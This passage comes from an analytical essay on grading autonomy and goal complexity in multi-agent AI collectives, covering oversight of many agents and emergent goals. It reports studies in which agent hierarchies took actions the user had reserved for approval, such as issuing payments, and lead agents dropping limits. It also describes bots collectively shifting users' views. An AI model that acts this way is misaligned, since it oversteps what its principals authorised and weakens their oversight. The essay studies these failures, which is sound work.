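| Epistemic | Independence of beliefs | 1 − *I*/*H*, where *H* is the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs and *I* is the information they share with the supervisor's beliefs |
| Executive | Action outside human approval | The probability that the agent takes an action outside the set its supervisor would approve |
| Evaluative | Difference in objectives | The distance between the agent's and the supervisor's ratings of outcomes, divided by the largest possible distance |
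| Social | Unsupervised contact with other agents | Self-initiated messages, divided by self-initiated plus human-directed messages plus one |

An action belongs to the approved set if the supervisor would choose it with more than half the probability it would have in a random draw. With ten possible actions, the cut-off is 5%. An agent that sends eight messages on its own initiative and one on a human's instructions has a social autonomy of 8/10.

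The supervisor in these definitions is human, so obeying another AI agent does not reduce a score. A worker that follows the lead agent in everything can have high executive autonomy if the lead agent gives orders that no human would have given. This meaning of "external" suits questions of human accountability. However, the social measure omits messages that a worker sends because the lead agent told it to, since they are neither self-initiated nor human-directed.

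Tibebu and Shemtaga also define an index for the whole group. They weight each agent's overall score by its number of outgoing links relative to the best-connected agent's, then average the results. The index can never exceed the highest individual score, so it can't reflect a case like the coding team.

Their main result is an impossibility theorem, which doesn't use this index. It concerns four conditions on how to divide responsibility for an outcome:

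- Only those who causally contributed to the outcome bear responsibility.
- Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome.
- At least one party has a non-trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when the group contains a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent. For each AI agent in such a loop, multiply executive by epistemic autonomy, and let *λ* be the lowest product. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − *λ*, because part of what the agents do depends on beliefs that others can't access. If the smallest loop has *k* parties, their shares therefore add up to at most *k*(1 − *λ*). Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so nobody else can take the remainder. The four conditions conflict when

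*λ* > 1 − 1/*k*.

In an invented example with ten human traders and compliance officers and eight trading agents, the smallest loop has three parties, so the threshold is about 0.667. With *λ* at 0.621, the three parties' shares of responsibility can total at most 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all of it. If *λ* rises to 0.7, the shares can total at most 0.9, and no one can bear the remaining tenth.

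The proof relies on three stated assumptions. The first is that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one. The second is that a party can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some causal effect on that outcome. The third is that feedback around a loop settles into a single equilibrium. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that small departures from the first assumption shift the threshold only slightly.

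The limit on foresight is a more serious problem. If *λ* is 1, the limit implies that everyone in the loop gives the outcome a probability of zero, even if the outcome happens nine times out of ten. People can foresee a common outcome without knowing what each agent believes. The proof infers a limit on the outcome's probability from a limit on how much information a party has about the outcome, but these are different quantities. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem for outcomes that were likely anyway. Simulations of 3,000 random groups matched the theorem, but Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that these test only whether the model is internally consistent.

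The theorem also barely applies to agents that supervise one another, because it requires a human in the loop, and the coding team's workers and reviewer form a loop without one. A corollary extends the limit on foresight to an AI agent that replaces the human supervisor, but the supervised agent's epistemic autonomy is still measured against a human. Two copies of a model may share most of their beliefs with each other but few with any human, so one copy could predict the other far better than the corollary allows, though it would also be more likely to make the same mistakes.

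### Separating authority, autonomy and accountability

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, propose tracking three dimensions over a system's lifetime. Decision authority concerns who makes decisions, which one could assess by looking at who has final approval, who can override a decision and who controls resources. Process autonomy is how far the system runs without human intervention, which one could measure by the proportion of decisions it makes without human approval. Accountability concerns who answers for the results, and depends on whether people can trace decisions and get explanations and redress. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated measures for these dimensions.

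The separation helps in analysing the coding team. When an AI reviewer replaces a human one, authority over releases passes to the AI and process autonomy rises. Accountability need not pass to the AI as well, and *Separating Capability from Permission* assigns it to the organisation that delegated the authority. Tibebu and Shemtaga, by contrast, argue that too much autonomy can make it impossible to assign responsibility to individuals. Their approach gives a precise threshold, but it depends on a doubtful proof. Engin and Hand's approach requires someone to choose the threshold. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, also warns against equating delegated authority with autonomy, and notes that authority may be spread over several stages of a decision.

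A system's formal authority can also differ from its actual authority. Engin and Hand describe clinical systems that are officially advisory but whose recommendations doctors rarely override, and suggest monitoring how often people override them. They also identify a point at which humans can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples or statistics.

### One person and a hundred agents

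A human overseer can reach that point quickly. Suppose one person oversees 100 agents, each of which takes 60 actions an hour and requests approval for one in 20. The operator then adds a reviewing agent that settles 90% of the requests and passes the rest to the person.

| | Person alone | With a reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests that reach the person per hour | 300 | 30 |
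| Time for each request | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Share of all actions that the person sees | 5% | 0.5% |

With 12 seconds per request, the person is likely to approve most of them without much thought, a problem that Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping. The reviewing agent gives the person time to think, but the person then sees only a tenth as many actions. The system stays at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale because the person is still an approver. The proportion of actions that go ahead without a human decision rises from 95% to 99.5%, which Engin and Hand's measure of process autonomy would reflect.

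Whether the change improves oversight depends on which requests the reviewing agent passes on. Suppose the person recognises half of harmful requests when spending 12 seconds on each, and 90% when spending two minutes. If the reviewing agent passes on a share *r* of the harmful requests and wrongly approves the rest, the person stops 0.9*r* of all harmful requests, which is more than half only if *r* is above about 56%. A reviewing agent with the same blind spots as the agents it reviews could easily pass on less than that.

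Neither arrangement covers the 5,700 actions an hour that agents take without asking permission. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

The person could judge the reviewing agent's decisions by checking some of them. Spending 90 seconds instead of two minutes on each of the 30 requests would free 15 minutes an hour, enough to check ten of the 270 requests that the reviewing agent settled, or 400 over a 40-hour week. A random sample of that size would show whether the reviewing agent regularly approves things that the person would refuse, but it probably wouldn't catch a rare but disastrous mistake.

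## Underspecification and goal complexity when a task is divided

If nobody checks most of what a collective does, the principal influences it mainly through the initial instruction. Underspecification refers to how much that instruction leaves open about how to do the task, and goal complexity refers to the structure of the goal.

Large, vague requests tend to be high on both, so the two are easy to confuse. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to "help me bake a good chocolate cake tonight". The assistant has to work out the ingredients, find sellers, and have everything delivered along with a recipe. This request has several subgoals and leaves open how to achieve each one. Other instructions are high on only one dimension:

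- "Choose a colour for this button" leaves thousands of options open, but the goal takes one step.
- A manual for overhauling an aircraft engine might have 800 steps in a fixed order. It leaves almost nothing open, although the goal has many parts that depend on one another.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels don't fully separate underspecification from goal complexity. From GC.3 upwards, an agent must be able to break down a goal. An agent that follows the manual demonstrates only GC.2, because the manual's writers have already broken down the goal. GC.5 includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives, but that ability can't be enough for GC.5, since even a simple chatbot makes some sense of a vague request.

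### How the coding team fills in a vague request

Suppose the human asks the coding team to "let our customers book appointments online".

1. The request leaves open whether customers need accounts, how far ahead they can book, whether they can cancel, and much else.
2. The lead agent decides that customers won't need accounts, can book up to eight weeks ahead and can cancel through a link. It divides the work into a store of time slots, a booking page, confirmation emails and a calendar for staff.
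3. Each worker gets one part with precise instructions, such as "write a function that takes a date and returns the free slots". The worker still makes small choices, for instance whether the function returns times as text or as numbers.
4. The lead agent merges the parts. The reviewer compares the result with the lead agent's instructions and sends back anything that doesn't work.
5. The deployment agent follows a fixed procedure to put the approved code into service.

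The lead agent makes most of the open choices in step 2. An assessor who read only the workers' instructions would conclude that the team needs to be told exactly what to do, but the lead agent supplied nearly all of that detail and the human almost none. The reviewer compares the code with the lead agent's version of the request, not the human's original. If the human wanted customers to have accounts, the code could pass every internal check without being what the human wanted.

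### Hierarchical task networks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest hierarchical planning as one way to make sense of goal complexity, with broad goals at the top, subgoals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. Research on automated planning has a formal version of this idea, the hierarchical task network. It distinguishes primitive tasks, which an agent can execute directly, from compound tasks, which it must first break down. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines the other components:

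- A task network is a pair (*T*, *ψ*), where *T* is a finite set of tasks and *ψ* is a set of constraints on them, for example on their order.
- A method is a pair (*c*, *tn*), where *c* is a compound task and *tn* is a task network that can replace it.

The planner starts with an initial task network and a description of the current situation. It applies methods to break down compound tasks until only primitive tasks remain. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), it searches for actions that accomplish the initial network, whereas an ordinary planner searches for actions that lead to a goal state. The result is a tree with compound tasks at the branching points and primitive tasks as the leaves. For the coding team, "offer online booking" is the root, "send confirmation emails" is a branch, and "write this line to this file" is a leaf.

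Goal complexity depends on the shape of the tree of subtasks and the constraints between its parts, while underspecification depends on how many different trees the instruction allows. A traditional planner picks from methods that its designers wrote in advance, so one can in principle count the possible trees. A language-model agent generates its own breakdown, so any count of the possible trees will be a rough estimate.

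### Counting open choices in bits

Underspecification can add up across members. Suppose the booking request leaves 1,024 equally likely plans open. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, picking one takes 10 bits, where a bit is a choice between two equally likely options. The lead agent picks one of 64 ways to break down the task, which settles 6 bits and leaves 16 plans. Each of the four workers then chooses between two options, which settles 1 bit. Together the team has settled 10 bits, although no member settled more than 6.

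The addition follows from the chain rule for conditional entropy. Let *R* be the request, *P* the final plan, *B* the breakdown, and *W*₁ to *W*₄ the workers' choices. The conditional entropy *H*(*P* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about the plan that remains for someone who knows the request. If the breakdown and the workers' choices together make up the plan, then

*H*(*P* | *R*) = *H*(*B* | *R*) + *H*(*W*₁ | *R*, *B*) + *H*(*W*₂ | *R*, *B*, *W*₁) + *H*(*W*₃ | *R*, *B*, *W*₁, *W*₂) + *H*(*W*₄ | *R*, *B*, *W*₁, *W*₂, *W*₃).

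In the example, this is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10.

Each term counts only what earlier choices leave open, which matters when the parts have to fit together. If the first two workers must use the same date format, the first worker's choice fixes the second's. The second worker's term is then 0, and the request leaves only 9 bits open, or 512 workable plans. But the second worker has to find out what the first one chose. If each picks a format at random without seeing the other's code, their formats will differ half the time and their parts won't fit together.

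The probabilities in this measure should describe the plans that the request allows, not the agents' habits, because a lead agent that always breaks the task down the same way is perfectly predictable but still decides something the human left open. The measure also treats all choices alike, so choosing between two date formats counts as much as deciding whether customers need accounts.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention entropy as a possible measure of goal complexity. It seems better suited to measuring underspecification, because picking one of 1,024 equally likely button colours involves 10 bits of entropy but hardly any structure.

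Whether the team exceeds its lead agent depends on how an assessor treats delegation. Chan and colleagues define underspecification by what a system can accomplish without being told how. The lead agent received the whole request and delivered a working product, so if using other agents counts as one of its abilities, it closed all 10 bits and the team only matches it. If the assessor instead grades each member only on its own part, the lead agent closed 6. The second approach is more consistent with grading members by their roles, but the definition allows both.

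### The team's goal complexity and its members'

The levels of goal complexity don't add up in this way. Illustrative grades for the coding team are:

| Member or unit | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | GC.4 | Breaks the request into many subgoals, then balances and sequences them |
| Workers and reviewer | GC.2 | Each pursues one goal through a longer sequence of actions |
| Deployment agent | GC.1 | Pursues one goal directly |
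| Team | GC.4 | Achieves the goal that the lead agent broke down |

The team matches its best member, as one would expect whenever a single agent holds the entire breakdown of the task, because that agent already has to handle the structure of the whole goal.

A collective could exceed every member if no member held the whole breakdown of the task. This might happen, for example, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *SearchSwarm* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to delegate, since each agent can work on its part separately and return a condensed result. Delegation can also happen at several levels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes an agent that carries out a narrow, strictly specified task from one that may divide its task further and delegate parts of it. It also describes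 a machine-learning design in which a "manager" learns to set useful subgoals for a "worker" without mastering the worker's actions, so an agent can direct work whose details it doesn't hold.

Suppose a top-level agent divides the replacement of an airline's booking system into six subsystems, and six other agents each divide one subsystem into simple subgoals. Each of the seven agents works at GC.3. The full plan has dozens of subgoals, some of which conflict across subsystems. For example, the new payment system may have to go live before the new seat reservations. If the six agents resolve these conflicts in pairs, the collective balances and sequences many subgoals, as GC.4 requires, although no agent does so for more than a small part of the plan. If the top-level agent resolves the conflicts instead, it has to work at GC.4, and the collective's goal complexity is no higher than that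 agent's.

No experiment has tested whether collectives reach a higher goal-complexity level in this way. To show that they do, an evaluator would have to establish that the collective balanced the subgoals successfully and that no single agent had enough information to do so.

### Whether a longer plan is a more complex one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use plan length as a proxy for goal complexity. This is reasonable for a single agent, because an agent working through a long task usually has to keep track of earlier steps. For a collective, the total plan length can be misleading.

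*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) studies requests for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books. Suppose a collective gets a similar request for 500 books, and a person would need two minutes for each, or almost 17 hours in total. A lead agent could give each book to a separate worker, so the longest chain of dependent steps would be only three: assign the book, look it up and add the answer to the list. Tracing a software fault could also take a programmer 17 hours, but the chain would be much longer because each test depends on the result of the last.

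A better measure would therefore report the longest chain of dependent steps alongside the total number of steps. Both can be calculated from a task network. *HDDL* (2019), which presents a language for describing planning problems, defines a task network as a partially ordered set of tasks, in which some tasks must come before others and the rest can run in any order.

The length of the longest chain can also underestimate complexity. Eight agents might each write one short piece of a program at the same time, so every chain is short, but all eight pieces have to use the same data in the same way. This is harder than writing eight unrelated pieces of the same size, so an assessor would also need to count the constraints that link the pieces.

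### When the parts don't fit

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested what happens when agents make linked choices separately. Two agents wrote different parts of the same Python class (a unit of code whose parts share data), and a program pasted the parts together. With full documentation, the combined code passed 58% of its tests on average over 51 tasks. When the agents got only the names and inputs of the parts, the average fell to 25%. When a single agent wrote the whole class, the same loss of documentation lowered the average from 89% to 56%.

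Chacón Sartori set up the experiment to produce clashes, telling one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, a different and often incompatible format. The two agents also couldn't see the code that sets up the shared data, while the single agent could. The results show that separate choices can ruin a combined product, but not how often ordinary teams make conflicting choices.

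In a follow-up, a third agent merged parts that the two agents had written from minimal instructions. When the third agent had the full documentation, the merged code passed 89% of tests, about as many as a single agent's code. A list of the conflicts between the parts didn't help. Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough for recovery. But the third agent may have used the specification to rewrite the class, in which case the experiment shows that one agent can do the job and is weaker evidence about how to coordinate several.

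### How intent gets lost in delegation

Even when the parts fit together, the product may not be what the human wanted. A single agent can misread a request, as in Shavit and colleagues' example of an assistant that is supposed to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys a plane ticket to Japan. Delegation adds opportunities for error because each agent restates the task for the next.

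Stojanovska and colleagues observed this with requests that listed titles without saying they were books. They compared a single agent that searched the web with a lead agent that had to send each item to a worker running on the same model. When asked about the 2026 book *The Night We Met*, a lead agent running on GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of the song of that name. The worker correctly answered 2015, so the collective failed at the user's task even though the worker had completed its own.

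The lead agent's additions were useful when it knew the book. GPT-5 often told its workers what kind of work a title was, and for older books it was right 93% of the time. For books that came out after its training data ended, it was right only 6% of the time, compared with 63% when GPT-5 did the search itself. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that a single agent recovers more easily because it sees its own assumptions next to the search results. In terms of the 10-bit example, the lead agent made a choice without the information it needed, and the worker treated that choice as part of the instructions.

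Information can also get lost when a worker reports back to the lead agent. When a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate. The lead agent saw only the worker's final answer, so it often couldn't tell that a search had failed or why. The test used simple factual questions and models from 2025, but better models would not automatically remove the problem, because it comes from what each agent is able to see.

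Limits on what agents may do can also be lost when a task is divided. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents were to prepare a batch of vendor payments without issuing any. The tools for the reserved actions were available throughout, and nobody tried to trick the agents. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. Teams with one level of supervisors did so in 2.7%, and teams with three levels in 19.8%.

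Xu and colleagues used a language model to judge the records of their experiments and found no steady increase in lost limits from the user's instructions as the hierarchy deepened. Over 70% of the losses happened the first time one agent passed the task to another. Deeper teams did more with tools after that point, so they had more opportunities to break a limit. Because depth, handoffs and tool use increased together in these experiments, it is hard to say which of them mattered.

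Most of the agents that violated the limit had apparently received it, so lost instructions don't explain most of the violations either. With Qwen3.7 Plus and three levels of supervisors, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found that the limit had been weakened or dropped in only 1.3%. Three of the other four models showed the same pattern. The judge missed about a sixth of losses in a comparison with human labels, which is too few to account for the difference.

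GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception: it lost the limit in 44.7% of team runs but hardly ever broke it. Xu and colleagues also combined a Sol lead agent with workers running on the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. When organised as hierarchies, these mixed teams took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and about 9% for all-Nano teams. The Sol lead agent dropped limits that Sol workers would probably have respected anyway, and the Nano workers then acted without them. Testing either model alone would not have revealed this risk.

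These results matter for grading goal complexity as well as for safety. Constraints add to a goal's complexity, so "prepare the payments without issuing any" is a more complex goal than "deal with the payments". A team that drops the constraint is pursuing a simpler goal than the one it was given. Checking only whether the team finished the required steps would miss this, since the hierarchies in Xu and colleagues' experiments finished them in 97.1% of tasks, more than single agents did. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes measuring what delegation loses against the mandate, meaning what the principal authorised, instead of against task success alone. Assessors should do the same when grading a collective's goal complexity.

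Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents in a long chain will pass on slightly wrong instructions without questioning them unless they are clearly forbidden. They recommend that agents delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise keep dividing it until the parts are small enough to verify. This would catch many errors within individual parts. But Chacón Sartori's agents could each write correct code that failed when combined, and the worker that looked up the song would have passed a check against its instructions, so someone also has to compare the combined result with the original request.

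### The panel and the market

The panel avoids these problems because all nine copies read the original question. Each copy settles everything the question leaves open, and the vote then selects one of the answers. If the question leaves 10 bits open, each copy settles 10 bits, and so does the panel. The panel also has the same goal complexity as its members, because voting adds no subgoals. For a question that takes several steps to answer, for example, both are at GC.2.

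The vote limits how open the question can be. If nine copies chose at random among 1,024 plans, there would be a 97% chance that each chose a different plan, leaving no majority. Copies of one model would agree more often, but a panel is still much better suited to choosing between a few answers than to designing a booking system.

The market has no underspecification level because nobody gives it instructions. Its members get instructions, such as "buy steel at a good price", and many of them might be at GC.2 or GC.3. The market as a whole is at GC.0 unless it pursues a goal that none of its members holds. Its trades could add up to millions of steps, but without a shared goal those steps don't form a plan.

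## Goal-directedness and goals that no member holds

In Chan and colleagues' sense, goal-directedness depends on how a system behaves, so a market could have a goal even if nobody gave it one. An assessor can therefore look for an objective that predicts what a collective does, regardless of its instructions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction to measure how goal-directed a system is. For each level of success that a system could have at a given objective, the method finds the most random behaviour that achieves that level. These behaviours serve as models of an agent with the objective, from incompetent to perfect. The system is goal-directed to the extent that the best-fitting model predicts its behaviour.

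Suppose a system opens one of eight boxes each round, and one box contains a prize that moves between rounds. The table shows how much better the best model predicts the system's choices than random guessing does.

| Behaviour | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| Always opens the prize box | 3 bits |
| Opens the prize box half the time, otherwise another box at random | About 0.6 bits |
| Opens boxes at random | 0 bits |
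| Never opens the prize box, otherwise chooses at random | About 0.2 bits |

The last system scores above zero because consistently avoiding the prize is also a predictable relation to it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a system could instead be counted as negatively goal-directed.

An assessor can apply the same idea to the joint behaviour of a collective. A collective has a goal that no member holds if an objective predicts what the members do together, including how they react when circumstances change, but no member would pursue that objective on its own.

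### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call a behaviour emergent if a collective exhibits it and none of its parts does on its own. They exclude mere accumulation, such as ten workers digging ten times as much as one. They distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals and illustrate both with termites. Mound-building is an emergent capability because a colony can do it and a single termite can't. It is also an emergent goal, because the goal "build a mound" predicts the colony's behaviour well and a single termite's badly.

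A collective can have new capabilities without having goals of its own, and vice versa. Hammond and colleagues describe three narrow AI systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together they could design and test dangerous compounds that none could design alone. If a human chooses the target, the collective has a new capability, but the goal is the human's. Conversely, a collective could behave as though it were trying to finish a project, but keep failing.

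Their example of an emergent goal is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out content that users dislike, but together the bots systematically shift users' political views. A steady shift alone wouldn't show that the bots have this goal, since it could be a side effect. A researcher could test this by blocking one route to the shift, for example by removing the posts that had moved opinion most. If the shift stops and the bots carry on as before, it was a side effect. If their joint behaviour changes in ways that restore the shift, a researcher who assumes the group has this goal can predict behaviour that the bots' separate tasks wouldn't lead them to expect.

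In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Their best evidence came from simpler systems, such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that built large structures without central coordination. The message-board collective in *The Hermon Moment* is a later candidate, but coordination on a project doesn't by itself show that no member had the project as a goal.

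### How a voting procedure can change what a collective pursues

A collective can adopt a decision that its members reject even if they are all consistent and follow the same rule. Suppose three agents may deploy a release only if it is effective and safe.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

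A majority of members thinks the release is effective and a majority thinks it is safe, yet a majority opposes deploying it. Pettit (2003) calls this the discursive dilemma in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Legal scholars had already found it in courts, where a majority of judges might find that a contract existed and a majority that the defendant breached it, yet a majority finds the defendant not liable.

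The agents' opinions don't settle what the collective should do. It depends on which votes count:

| Procedure | Collective's view | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on effectiveness and safety, then apply the rule | Effective and safe | Deploy |
| Vote only on deployment | Don't deploy, for no agreed reason | Wait |
| Keep the votes on effectiveness and deployment | Effective but unsafe | Work on safety |
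| Keep the votes on safety and deployment | Safe but ineffective | Work on features |

When a decision depends on three conditions, the collective can even do what every member opposes. In Pettit's example, employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund safety measures. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the measures would work and the loss is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has a two-to-one majority. If a chairperson takes a vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results, the group makes the sacrifice.

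One such decision is not yet a goal, but a procedure that runs many times produces a pattern. Suppose three agents judge releases on effectiveness, safety and cost, a release must pass all three criteria, and each agent approves each criterion independently 70% of the time. An agent deciding alone would deploy 34% of releases. Three agents that take a majority vote on the final decision would deploy 27%, and three that take a majority vote on each criterion would deploy 48%. An observer who knew only these rates might conclude that the first group was more cautious than its members and the second more eager, although the members of both groups are identical. Copies of a single model would probably agree more often than independent agents, which would narrow the gap.

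A better procedure can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, restate a theorem that they proved two years earlier. It applies to two or more members who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgements, including everything that follows from them, and also meet three conditions:

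- It accepts every combination of individually consistent judgements.
- It gives all members equal weight.
- The collective judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Voting on effectiveness and safety breaks the last condition, because the decision to deploy then depends on votes about other questions. Giving a lead agent the final word breaks the condition of equal weight. List and Pettit conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition can't generally be a function of its members' judgements on that proposition. So an assessor may know how each agent would vote on deployment without knowing whether the team will deploy.

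This can also happen when a team votes on questions at different times. Pettit points out that a group settling questions one at a time will sooner or later face one that its earlier answers already decide. A coding team might record on Monday that a release is effective and on Tuesday that it is safe, then find on Friday that most of its agents oppose deployment. It would then have to overrule either its earlier answers or its current majority.

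Researchers disagree about what the dilemma proves. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test and concludes that the dilemma is a matter of institutional design and does not support the existence of group minds. On this view, the dilemma suggests that we hold individual agents and majority voting to different standards of rationality. That may well be right about minds, but the procedure still matters because it is part of the arrangement that an assessor is grading.

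The dilemma also assumes sincere votes. Agent 2 in the first table could prevent deployment under the first procedure by pretending to find the release ineffective. The outcome would then match what most agents wanted, and the assessor would need to know the agents' aims as well as their votes.

### A causal test for collective agents

Jørgensen and colleagues offer a more general test, which doesn't require the group to vote. It has four steps:

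1. Describe the members in a causal game, which is a diagram of their decisions, the chance events around them, the results they care about, and how each of these affects the others. The game also includes the rule behind each part, such as an agent's policy (how it chooses its actions) or the chance that an action succeeds.
2. Build a simpler model in which a single decision-maker stands for the group. Specify how outcomes in the detailed model translate into outcomes in the simple one, and how interventions translate.
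3. Intervene in the detailed model, for instance by changing a reward, and make the corresponding change in the simple model. The results have to match.
4. Check whether the single decision-maker always gives a best response to some utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a best response is a choice that makes the expected number as high as possible given everything else.

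If *V* stands for the outcomes in the detailed model, *τ* for their translation, *y* for an intervention and *ω*(*y*) for its counterpart, the third step requires

*P*(*τ*(*V*) after *y*) = *P*(*V*′ after *ω*(*y*)),

where *V*′ stands for the outcomes in the simple model. This has to hold for every intervention that the translation covers, and also when nobody intervenes. When the detailed model has several possible equilibria, the simple model has to reproduce all of them.

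The interventions matter because many objectives can explain the behavior of a system that nobody disturbs. A team that releases code every Friday could be trying to satisfy its customers or to meet a weekly quota. These explanations predict different behavior only if something changes, such as the customers asking for slower releases.

### The actor and the critic

The clearest case of a goal that no member holds comes from actor-critic algorithms, a family of methods for training an AI system by reward. The actor chooses actions to maximise the reward that the critic predicts. The critic chooses predictions to minimise the squared difference between predicted and real reward. Neither has the goal of high real reward, since the actor responds only to predictions and the critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one.

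In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, the actor has two possible actions, which lead to one of two states with different chances of reward. Some invented numbers show how the pair behaves:

| | Chance of reaching state 1 | Reward probability at first | After swapping the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 30% | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Action 1 | 80% | 0.76 | 0.34 |

At first, state 0 gives a reward with probability 0.2 and state 1 with probability 0.9, so action 0 leads to a reward with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. The critic's best predictions are the two figures in the middle column, so the actor picks action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two states' rewards, the critic revises its predictions and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised real reward would do the same in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for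 every setting of these probabilities, so the simple model passes the test with real reward as its utility. Earlier work had suggested this single-agent view without arguing for it.

The actor doesn't have this goal by itself. If the experimenter swaps the rewards but leaves the critic's old predictions in place, the actor keeps choosing action 1, even though that action now earns less than half as much as action 0. Someone who only watched the actor in ordinary use would have no reason to suspect that it lacks the goal on its own.

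The proof assumes a perfect critic, but real critics make mistakes, particularly early in training, and the pair then maximises something between real and predicted reward. The simple model also contains no critic, so its translation doesn't cover interventions on the critic. An attacker who tampered with the critic's predictions could therefore make the pair pursue something else entirely without contradicting the proof.

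A collective can therefore be an agent even if its members have different goals, and a shared goal does not guarantee that it is one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that share a payoff. If both choose 1, they get 2. If both choose 0, they get 1, and otherwise they get nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. The pair fails the test under best-response rationality, but it passes if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt. Giving a team a common instruction is thus not enough to make it act as one, since the result also depends on how the members reason about one another.

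### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested a graded version of the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, but they differ in how much. The detailed model has every citizen as a player, and the simple model has only the countries, each with a utility of the form

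*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *A*, *B* and *D* describe the country's preferences. The interventions reduced citizens' appetite for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned from 1,000 such interventions how to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, and the researchers tested it on 500 others.

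They compared three voting mechanisms:

- In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honest reports their best choice. The country then picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- In median voting, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels.
- With a random dictator, the country draws one citizen by lot and follows that citizen's preferences.

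The simulation's size makes it hard to see how differently these rules treat the same opinions. Suppose a country has three citizens who want pollution levels of 1, 2 and 9, and who dislike departures from their ideal equally. Ignoring other countries, VCG voting gives 4, which no citizen wanted, median voting gives 2, and the random dictator gives 1, 2 or 9.

The baseline in the results always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention. Errors are averages over the test interventions, summed across the five countries.

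| Voting mechanism | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Country model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG voting | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

With VCG voting, each country provably acts on a single utility function, the sum of its citizens' utilities, so the small remaining error comes from the network's learning. No citizen needs to hold that sum as a goal, although a citizen with exactly average preferences would act on it too. There is no such proof for median voting, but the country model still predicts it well.

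The random dictator fails because the same preferences can lead to very different pollution levels, depending on which citizen the country draws. The country model predicts one level for each intervention, so no translation can make its predictions right for every draw. The baseline is also much worse here than for the other mechanisms, since one citizen's preferences vary far more than the total over hundreds of citizens. If a country drew a dictator once and kept them, it would act consistently, but toward a goal that one of its members already had.

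These results are weaker evidence of collective agency than they appear. If *α* = *A*/*B* and *δ* = *D*/*B*, a country's best response to the others is

*q* = *α*/2 − *δQ*.

Solving this for *α* gives *α* = 2(*q* + *δQ*), so for any pollution level there is a value of *α* that fits it. The network set each country's *α* using the changes in all countries. It could therefore have matched any outcome that depends predictably on citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behaved like agents. A harder test would let each country's *α* depend only on its own citizens and check whether the country responds correctly when preferences change elsewhere. The proof implies that VCG voting would pass, but the simulation doesn't show whether median voting would. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism.

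### When a collective cannot be an agent

For safety, it would be useful to show that a group of AI systems can't form an agent with a goal of its own. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. It concerns non-trivial agents, which are best responders that would change their policy in at least some circumstances. Suppose the simple model passes the matching test, and every change one could make to it corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The group's decision-maker is then not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

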